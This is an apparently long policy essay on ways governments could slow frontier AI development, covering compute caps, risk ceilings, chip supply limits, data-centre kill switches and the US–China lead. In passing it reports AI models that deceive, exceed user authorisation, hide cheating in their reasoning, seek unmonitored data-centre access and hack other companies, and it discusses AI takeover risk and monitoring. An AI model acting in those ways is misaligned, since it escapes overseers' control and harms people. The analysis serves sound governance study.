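A fixed cap would be stricter than a lag in the long run, because models above the limit could never do research, however old they became. The AI Futures Project thinks one country could keep a fixed cap only if it were fairly high, presumably because foreign competitors would keep improving their own research models.

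The most extreme version bans all use of AI in AI R&D. By the Automated Coder milestone, AI coding would be so valuable to a company that it would have a very strong reason to cheat.

Choussat and Khoja propose narrower limits on autonomous research for whole-lab inspection, such as a maximum time that agents may work alone. People could still use AI as an assistant, so these limits would be less disruptive but would leave most of the current acceleration in place. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people still control Anthropic's research and that the gains come largely from using models as assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role, so a ban on it may have little effect now but a much larger one later.

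### Limits on post-training

These rules restrict who does the research, but a company could still greatly improve its models through post-training. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. A ban that covered only pre-training would not have prevented that further training.

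Under Choussat and Khoja's proposal, inspectors could block a model that post-training had improved too much, or ban the kind of training environment that produced the gain. Besides safety and medicine, their list of permitted subjects might include formally verified code, which is software mathematically proven to do what its designers specified.

Formally verified code is an exception, because training on it would probably make a model better at programming, which is a large part of AI R&D. Inspectors therefore couldn't approve a dataset just because its subject was on the list. They would still have to test the model for wider gains.

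A limit on each training run would also be easy to evade. If every run could add one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company could add ten points with ten runs. Regulators could prevent this by limiting the total gain over a year, though they would have to decide how much of that gain came from the permitted training.

### A ceiling on each company's risk

The AI Futures Project considers all these limits imperfect proxies for the danger. Its fourth option, which it regards as the best if governments can carry it out well, is a risk threshold. The government would require several independent assessors to estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that risk below a ceiling. Assessors would have the same access to the company as an employee. Regulators would combine the assessors' estimates in a weighted average,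 using the same weights for every company.

Assessors have to estimate the risk before an accident happens, because nobody can learn from one that permanently disempowers humanity. They also have to consider everything the company is doing, since new algorithms and models could change the danger within weeks.

The group gives an example with three frontier companies, though it says it is highly uncertain about the numbers. In it, assessors expect that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to get from Automated Coder to a system that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75%, and think the United States could use risk thresholds to reduce it to around 40% while staying ahead of China.

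Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent takeover risk of *r*, the chance of avoiding a takeover is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. Setting this equal to 60% gives *r* = 0.94%, or about 1% per company per month. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Total risk | Period | Companies | Risk per company per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (full speed) | 18 months | 3 | 2.5% |
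| 40% (the group's example) | 18 months | 3 | 0.94% |
| 40% | 30 months | 3 | 0.57% |
| 40% | 18 months | 5 | 0.57% |
| 1% | 18 months | 3 | 0.02% |

The example spreads the risk over 18 months, the time the transition would take at full speed, but a rule that slows companies down should make the transition longer. If it took 30 months and the ceiling stayed at 1% a month, the total risk could reach about 60% (third row). Regulators would need to limit the total risk over the whole transition, and lower the monthly ceiling if the transition took longer than they expected or if new companies joined. The ceiling also can't be the same every month, because the AI Futures Project expects the early stages to be safer than the later ones. An average of 1% would therefore allow some months to exceed 1%.

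The group calls its own threshold "enormously high". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The threshold is high because the group based it on what it thinks one country could achieve against a competitor, not on what anyone would consider safe. The United States could lower the threshold if China adopted similar rules, or raise it if China accelerated.

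Even a 1% risk limit might be very hard to meet. A company might need plans for what to do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if it caught a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. It would also have to convince the assessors that managers would follow those plans when doing so was expensive.

### What a risk ceiling rewards

The main advantage of a risk ceiling is that it slows companies most when they are doing something dangerous. Most of the delay from a constant limit on research compute comes earlier, so the AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk regime to such a limit. It also prefers a well-run risk regime to the lag rule.

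A ceiling on risk also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs. For example, a model's written reasoning can reveal that it plans to cheat, but training can teach the model to hide this. A company could lower its assessed risk by avoiding that kind of training, even if the model was less efficient as a result. It could also pay for better monitoring, or give a named person the power to withdraw a misbehaving model from internal use. Neither a compute cap nor a lag rule rewards these steps. The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer.

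Some dangers are hard to include in the estimate. A company that reaches a new level of capability gives rivals a better model to steal or imitate, and the resulting risk may appear later and elsewhere. A limit on near-term risk may also do little to encourage alignment research that takes years to produce results.

How much a ceiling on risk would slow development depends on how far good practice can reduce that risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei includes risk assessments and speed limits in his principles for legislation, and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei mostly asserts this. If Amodei is right, companies could keep building under a ceiling much lower than 1%. But if nobody knows how to get the risk below the ceiling, the rule halts development, and the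 pressure to raise the ceiling will be intense.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The worked example requires precise risk estimates. In it, a company racing at full speed creates a risk of about 2.5% a month, compared with about 1% for one that obeys the rule. Assessors whose estimates were off by a factor of three could mistake one for the other, and they would have no past takeovers to check their estimates against.

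They would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project suggests using early signs, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre. A later sign, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, would be clearer, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then.

A monthly risk ceiling would require evaluators to answer a much harder question than how much AI is speeding up a company's research, and to answer it faster. METR spent about 11 weeks studying that simpler question at Anthropic, which finished training at least one new model in that time. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain.

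Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, well below METR's figure of 1.9, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

It is unclear whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed, based on her colleagues' report and the company's policy.

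Averaging several estimates helps only if their errors differ. Whoever chose the assessors and their weights would also largely decide the outcome. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and another at 5%. The simple average is 2.6%, which exceeds the 1% ceiling, but giving the first assessor 85% of the weight lowers the average to 0.92%.

### Pressure on the assessors

Companies would have a lot of money at stake in the estimate, and they control most of the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and a slowdown should keep such information from spreading, but the redactions also stop outsiders from checking the conclusions.

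METR has some independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, METR also published its finding that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. But Anthropic had invited METR to make the assessment. A law could give assessors a right of access, so that a company couldn't punish them by ending the arrangement, and let them show the full evidence to the regulator.

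Governments could also abuse the system. Because a risk estimate is a judgement, it would be very hard to prove bias if officials pressured assessors to rate a disfavoured company as dangerous. Abuse would be easier to detect under a compute floor, which sets the same percentage for every company and leaves evidence that others can check if an auditor ignores a violation. IFP makes resistance to misuse one of its five tests for any new policy, and warns in particular against concentrating power in a few companies. Strict safety standards could have that effect if only the largest companies could afford to meet them.

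Companies could also agree among themselves on a ceiling for risk. The AI Futures Project thinks trusted assessments might let them reduce risk step by step, each responding to the others' restraint. It considers this very fragile, because a single company could return to racing and the rest would follow.

### What companies already do

No company yet operates under a risk ceiling like the one in the example. The AI Futures Project says many companies now share information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report by answering high-level questions or letting METR run tests. But the report contains no numerical estimates of risk, which a ceiling would need.

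Companies have gone further with safety cases, which other industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments for deploying a system. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

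OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would make safety documents a condition for continuing frontier training. They treat full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's guidelines require each safety case to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it, according to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate view of the risk, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run.

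Even after approval, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and the company must have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the safety case. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. Bu reports that OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that they would necessarily be enough but thinks full implementation would be a huge improvement.

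By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Some of these decisions may go to the company's Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These people can stop a run, but they belong to the organisation that wants the model, unlike the independent assessors in the AI Futures Project's proposal.

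Both leading companies have also delayed training until they judged that their safeguards met standards they had set themselves. OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August partly to gather more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and The Straits Times reports that it will wait longer if its safety and security work has not progressed enough.

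IFP says that laws in California and New York require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but don't require disclosures specific to automated AI R&D. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its models hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress that month, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to regularly send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

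## Slowing the supply of computing power

Lag rules and risk ceilings only work if auditors can tell what a company is doing with its chips. If they can't, governments could instead limit the supply of new chips by restricting production or exports, stopping companies from building data centres, or taxing what AI systems produce so that new chips earn less. None of these measures requires finding existing chips or checking what runs on them.

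| Measure | Where it acts | When the frontier would feel it | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on chip production | Chip factories and their suppliers | Months to about a year | Existing chips, better algorithms |
| Export controls on chips | Sales to particular countries | Months, in those countries | Chips sold everywhere else |
| Export controls on chipmaking tools | Factories in particular countries | Years | Tools those factories already have |
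| Data-centre moratorium | Building permits and grid connections | A year or more | Existing sites, sites elsewhere |
| Tax on AI output | Sales to customers | Uncertain, because it works through investment | Research inside the company |

The times are rough estimates, because no government has used any of these measures to slow AI development as a whole.

### Ceilings on chip production

A production ceiling would limit how much AI computing power factories may produce each year. Inspectors could enforce it at a few plants, because few companies make advanced processors and the memory those processors need.

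Even a generous ceiling on chip production would have a large effect, because the world's stock is growing fast. A stock of about 20 million H100e that grows 3.3-fold a year must have gained about 14 million in the past year. The table shows what would happen if factories kept adding 14 million a year, halved that number or stopped, assuming no chips wear out.

| New H100e a year | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
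|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling (3.3-fold growth) | 66 million | 220 million | 720 million |
| 14 million | 34 million | 48 million | 62 million |
| 7 million | 27 million | 34 million | 41 million |
| None | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |

The leading companies could delay the effect of a ceiling by buying other people's chips. If Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI hold about a quarter of the world's AI compute, buying all the rest would give them four times as much as they have now, equal to 14 months of normal growth. Rising prices would stop them long before that, but they could probably outbid universities and smaller firms for some time. They could also move chips from serving customers to research, so a ceiling would work better alongside a cap on research compute.

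A ceiling doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms either. If the stock of compute stayed fixed while the amount needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, effective compute would still grow at about half its present rate (in logarithmic terms). One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thinks that heavy restrictions on supply would, in many scenarios, delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years on their own. That seems too optimistic unless algorithmic progress slows too. If superintelligence were four years away at full speed, halving the pace would add only four years. To add 15, algorithmic progress would have to fall to less than half its present rate, and to add 30, to about a quarter. This could happen, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but nobody knows how much a shortage would slow them.

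Another proposal in the same discussion is to dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the leading factories and the machines that equip them, and disperse the teams who know how to build them. Its proposer expects that rebuilding all this and training cutting-edge systems again would take 10 to 20 years, so the race couldn't restart immediately if the agreement failed.

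The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage while the legal projects had far more, but if everyone else had given up their chips, the secret project might keep improving its algorithms for a decade and then automate AI research. The proposer answered that most of the hidden chips would probably fail after about five years of use, and that the project could not buy replacements.

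Wear would also shrink the legal stock of chips, though slowly at first. If every chip lasted exactly five years and production stopped today, about 90% of today's capacity would still work after three years and 70% after four, because most of it is very new. Almost none would work after five. Real chips would fail more gradually, and careful owners could make them last longer.

Calero rejects limits on factories because he thinks they would cause overwhelming collateral damage and be poorly aimed at the risk, but he gives no figures. A ceiling on AI chips alone should do much less damage than closing factories that also make processors for phones and laptops. But it would still raise the price of every AI service, including harmless ones.

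### Export controls

Export controls limit who can buy chips, but they don't by themselves reduce how many chips factories make. If Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it can probably sell it to an American company, because AI companies are short of compute. Controls could therefore slow China while slightly speeding up the companies at the frontier. They slow the frontier only if the leading country uses its longer lead to slow its own companies.

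Kokotajlo described his group's Plan B on the Lawfare podcast in August 2026. Under this plan, the United States would slow its own companies and also try to slow China against its will. Strict export controls are the moderate version.

Controls on chips start to work as soon as deliveries stop, although smugglers replace some of the lost supply. Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to work, because a factory can keep using the machines it has. Tool controls may matter more in the long run, since a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own. Without them, a chip ban could help China build a supply chain that no foreign government can restrict.

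Controls are also vulnerable to lobbying. Tom Davidson of Forethought points to Nvidia's success in persuading the US government to remove controls on its chips.

### The Texas pause on data centres

A moratorium stops companies from building new data centres or connecting them to the grid. Texas introduced a partial one on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid. No more projects can go ahead until the audit is complete. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports new requests for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres. That would supply more than 300 million H100s, about 16 times the world's present stock, assuming roughly 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips. Many of the requests are probably speculative.

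Texas paused pending data center grid connections to audit each project, not to slow AI. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026), the audit examines each project's power demand, water use, public incentives, ownership and effect on the community. These criteria don't depend on what the chips will compute, so a site for frontier training could pass as easily as any other.

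The order also has large gaps. Bavto (2026), in *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*, points out that it does not ban construction or automatically affect existing sites. Projects outside ERCOT follow a different process. Some Texas municipalities have adopted their own moratoriums, and GovTech reports that municipalities are facing lawsuits.

ERCOT later announced that it would finish the audit in December and approve no large data centres before the November midterm elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. On that timetable, the pause in approvals will last about four months. Since a very large data centre takes around a year to build and fill with chips, the effect would come mostly in 2027 or later and would probably be small.

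A longer local pause might move construction elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that an American data centre would lose more from a one-year delay than from a doubling of electricity prices, and about three times as much as from moderate tariffs on AI servers. A developer facing a long wait therefore has good reason to consider building abroad. In Carnegie's ranking of countries, India would rise from fifth place to second, ahead of the United States, if it could build a year faster.

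Even a worldwide moratorium would be a blunt way to slow frontier AI development. Calero objects that it would restrict the use of AI as much as training and research. It would hold back weaker systems, which benefit the economy and give institutions a chance to adapt before stronger ones arrive. It would also restrict specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk. And unless governments also limited chip production, factories could keep making chips that went into storage until the moratorium ended.

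### Taxes on AI output

A flat token tax would charge the same amount for every token, a short piece of text, whichever AI model produced it. Calero argues that this would do little to reduce the risk of misalignment or catastrophic misuse, because those dangers come mostly from more capable models rather than more widely used ones. To address unemployment, he prefers his proposed tax that rises with capability.

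Calero accepts that a token tax could slow research indirectly, since companies with less revenue have less to invest. But the effect is hard to predict, and it might take years if investors kept paying for research. Compute floors are meant to move chips from research to customers, but a token tax could do the opposite, because it makes serving customers less profitable and leaves internal research untaxed.

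### Why unused chips could make a collapse more dangerous

Limits on supply slow the growth in chips while research continues. Plan A mostly slows progress in algorithms instead, while the countries in the deal build many more chips. Davidson argued in July 2026 that this could make the world more dangerous if the deal broke down. He compared the growing stock of chips to tinder piled up inside a city by people trying to keep a fire outside its gates.

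In the scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal failed, AI systems could use all of this compute to improve their successors. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times more compute makes this process five times faster. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo gave a lower estimate of about three times faster. The table shows how long a year's progress at the 2030 pace would take under each assumption.

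| Effect of ten times more compute | If the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is 3 times faster | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| Progress is 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |

Both rows depend on the assumption that extra compute can speed up everything. A commenter on the Forethought essay objects that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week to show a result, more chips won't produce the result sooner. If waits like this made up 10% of a year's work, a year's progress would take at least 36 days, however many chips were available. AI systems might find ways to avoid some of these waits, but making a year's progress in 14 hours looks very unlikely.

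Even a few weeks would leave governments little time to react, and anyone who broke the deal could go even faster by using published algorithms that the deal banned. As chips spread during the 2030s, more countries and companies would have enough compute to race ahead. Each might break the deal because it feared that another was about to.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson says that if a rapid takeoff was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a takeoff and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could raise the risk a lot.

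A cap on research compute has a weaker version of the same problem. Calero suggests that over several years the cap might reduce demand for chips and so slow the growth of the overhang, though he isn't confident.

### Why Plan A still builds more chips

The AI Futures Project prefers progress to come from more compute rather than better algorithms, because algorithms can leak to hidden projects, while chips have to be made, moved and powered. Kokotajlo argues in the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects. If a hidden project started with 1% of the world's chips and the open stock then grew 100-fold, the hidden project's share would fall to about 0.01%. If the open stock were frozen instead, the hidden project would keep about 1% and could copy any leaked algorithms.

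Building more chips also lets developers choose safer designs. A large model that reasons in ordinary language is easier to monitor than a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Davidson agrees this is a big advantage but thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems anyway.

The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction to deal with the danger that chips built up during a deal would speed up AI development if the deal collapsed. New data centres would have kill switches that both the American and Chinese governments could use. In case someone had sabotaged the switches, the United States would build its new sites in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. This would give the owner good reason to destroy the chips before the rival took them. If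 the deal broke down, both countries would lose their new chips and return to roughly the computing power they had at the start.

Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe. He thinks Plan A could go ahead without it but would be riskier. He also thinks kill switches are less likely to start a war than missiles aimed at data centres.

### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

Davidson doubts that this would work in practice. Governments might need several days to detect a violation, by which time the cheating country could have finished building a superintelligence or copied its models and methods to another site. It could also have disabled the switches or sent troops to defend the data centres. And if a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its chips within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

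His main worry is that nobody would order the destruction of a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks, but here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a violation. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would lose its own and fall further behind. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the protected stocks that would survive.

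The damage would also extend well beyond data centres, because a country that kept its chip factories could replace its chips, and one that kept its robots could rebuild the factories. Davidson concludes that most of the physical economy would have to be destroyed. One fix he suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

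The host countries might not cooperate either. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. He adds that making data centres easy to destroy doesn't necessarily make the situation stable.

### Choosing between limits on chips and limits on research

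Davidson's alternative is to ban new compute and new chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. He isn't sure that this is safer overall, but he would start there because it is easier to reverse. A government could later relax a production ban and allow more chips, whereas if it had let the stock grow, it would have to persuade owners to destroy expensive chips.

Davidson's plan does need some control over research, and that may be its weakest point. A reader replying to Forethought argues that software progress is less predictable than hardware progress and harder to govern, since someone might discover a method that needs far less data. To reduce leaks, Davidson would improve security. He would also favour algorithms that work only on very large numbers of chips, and design hardware and software together so that stolen code would run badly on other machines.

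The dispute depends mostly on whether governments could detect a violation within hours and would then destroy the chips. If so, the AI Futures Project has the better case, because a large open stock would outweigh hidden projects and would be destroyed if the deal broke down. If not, the extra chips would probably make a breakdown worse, especially if more compute speeds up research a lot. But the risk from hidden projects is still a reason to let the open stock grow, especially for someone who expects the deal to last but thinks many chips are missing.

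The same reader thinks good enough verification would solve most of the problems with mutual destruction. Governments that need a fallback measure may not have that verification, so for them a production ceiling looks safer than a large build-up of chips. They could enforce the ceiling at the factories even if they couldn't check data centres.

China would have less reason to accept a ceiling, though. Just before the deal in the scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%. A complete production ban would freeze that gap, whereas Plan A raises China's share to 20% by 2040. Davidson sees China's larger share as a drawback of Plan A, because he worries that China might win a race if the deal collapsed. But to get China to sign, the United States might have to offer it a larger share of the production the ceiling still allowed.

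## Slowing down without a rival's agreement

If China won't join a deal on any terms, the United States can still slow its own companies for as long as its lead lasts. Compute floors, lag rules and risk ceilings can all operate inside one country. The time these measures gain depends on how far behind China is and how fast it would progress without new American models to learn from.

### How a lead becomes time

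Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. If the United States stopped and China continued at its usual speed, China would catch up in about seven months. The lead would last longer if the United States only slowed down, or if China slowed down too.

Suppose American progress falls to a fraction *a* of its usual speed and Chinese progress to a fraction *c*. The lead then shrinks by *c* − *a* months every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*c* − *a*) months. The table uses a lead of seven months.

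| American progress | China at full speed | China at 75% | China at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 25% of usual speed | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 50% of usual speed | 14 months | 28 months | No limit |

If China stays at full speed, the United States can delay its progress by only seven months before China draws level. It could use up that delay by stopping for seven months or by running at half speed for 14. Dario Amodei described this limit in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". The United States has more time if China's speed depends on American progress.

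### What China would lose if the United States stopped

The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says catching up would take longer because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Peter Wildeford guesses 10 to 14 months, for similar reasons. Both catch-up estimates are judgements published without a calculation.

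ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* comes closer to a test. It starts from an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes. The growth rates used earlier for chips and algorithms give a similar lead before distillation, about 14.5 months.

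ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow. It suggests that following is probably worth even more than IFP's figure for distillation, because a lab that waits a few months can also buy the same training datasets and environments for far less. American companies also keep their best models internal for a while, which adds about two months to the true lead by ChinaTalk's estimate.

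But catching up now could take China less time than the lag it would have if it had never been able to follow American labs, because Chinese labs have already learned from today's American models. If those lessons keep helping them build stronger models, they might close a gap of 6.5 months in about 6.5 months. If each lesson helps only up to the level of the model it came from, their own research would first have to reach the level they have copied, and catching up would take the full 13 months.

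Stopping American training doesn't end distillation, either. Companies required to use all their compute to serve customers would keep selling their best released models, and Chinese labs could keep training on those models' answers until they caught up and had nothing left to copy. A year therefore seems realistic only if American companies also block most of this copying. Otherwise, a government should probably plan for seven to nine months, with the extra two months allowing for unreleased models.

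Some sources put China closer than this. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. However, a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 5% below the 152.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but an American model, o4-mini, had passed DeepSeek's score seven and a half months earlier. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, also looked level with American models on several benchmarks, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that it had not caught up. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

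A bigger uncertainty is whether Chinese labs could speed up through better algorithms. *America First* credits them with several techniques that are now central to American models. But labs with more compute can run more experiments, so they are at least as likely to find the next improvement. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

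Because of this imbalance, a compute cap would also harm the United States less than one might expect. A sixfold cut in American research compute, like the fall from 60% to 10% considered earlier, would still leave the top American labs with 2.7 times as much research compute as the top Chinese labs, if both had been using the same share of their compute for research before the cut. A ChinaTalk article predicts that restrictions of this kind would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

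### Why better security lengthens the usable time

Security can extend a lead by slowing the follower, without requiring the leader to speed up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those built at home and those obtained from the United States through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. It singles out distillation because this route plausibly matters a great deal and companies can do something about it.

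Anthropic and OpenAI have started to make their models harder to distill by hiding the models' full reasoning and looking for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic has early evidence, reported by ChinaTalk, that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

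Coding is the hardest skill to protect from copying. A customer who uses a model to write software has to see its edits and the tools it calls, and a Chinese lab can run tests to find out which code works. Anthropic has disclosed a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba that targeted software engineering and other long tasks. A lab that copied those skills could use them to speed up its own AI R&D.

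Theft would be worse than distillation. If a spy copied a model's parameters, most of the lead would disappear immediately. If the chance of this were 5% a month, the chance of at least one theft during a 14-month slowdown would be 51%. Better security that cut the monthly chance to 1% would lower the 14-month risk to 13%.

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems, so if these companies raced to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. If they slowed down while rushing to improve security, the United States' lead might be smaller at first but larger by the time AI became superhuman. A slowdown without better security would not have this benefit.

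Some slowdown rules could help the follower. Under the nine-month lag rule, a Chinese lab with a customer account could use a new American model for AI R&D nine months before its developer could. A government that adopted the rule would need to strictly limit who could buy the newest models or what buyers could use them for.

ChinaTalk considers the opposite arrangement, in which companies keep building but wait longer before releasing each model. If China gains six months by following American releases, and every American release comes six months later, China loses about as much time as the United States does, so the balance between their public models may barely change. But the delay wouldn't slow development inside the companies, and people outside them would find out later what AI could do.

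### The argument about losing to China

The Trump administration says the United States can't pause. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that keeping the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

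The same administration has been willing to delay American products. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models faced no such restrictions. The US measures held back releases but didn't limit what companies could develop.

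The argument against slowing alone is that a less careful rival would build the dangerous system anyway, and would then control it. MIRI, which wants a halt, partly agrees. It calls a unilateral halt by the leading country "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. If alignment takes many years to solve, 14 months won't be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that about a year could still reduce the risk substantially if the United States used it wisely, but it accepts that an international agreement could provide far more time.

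The group's first reply to the objection is that China might slow down as well. The Center for American Progress explains why this could be in the Chinese Communist Party's interest. A rogue AI that caused chaos across the country would threaten the party's rule, and the party probably thinks a reckless American company is more likely to build one than a Chinese company it can control. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it first had to prove they worked on its own companies. An American slowdown would help meet that condition.

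Chinese leaders might also treat an American pause as a chance to catch up, and the CCTV post doesn't commit them to slowing down. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir doubts that Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead, or that Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't verify. These are good reasons not to count on China to follow, but the United States doesn't need China to follow if the slowdown doesn't use up the American lead.

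The United States could also speed up again if China got too close. This would work only if the government noticed in time and companies could restart quickly. If intelligence agencies needed two months to confirm that China was catching up and companies needed another month to restart, a seven-month lead would allow a complete pause of only four months. The extra chips made during the pause would help the companies regain their lead, but would also make the jump in capabilities larger when the pause ended.

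Slowing down would also give auditors and regulators practice, a more modest benefit that doesn't depend on China. Auditors would learn how to check compute use, and regulators would find out which rules companies could get around. If a deal became possible later, the United States would have working rules to offer. The practice could justify a mild slowdown even for someone who doubted that a year would make much difference to alignment.

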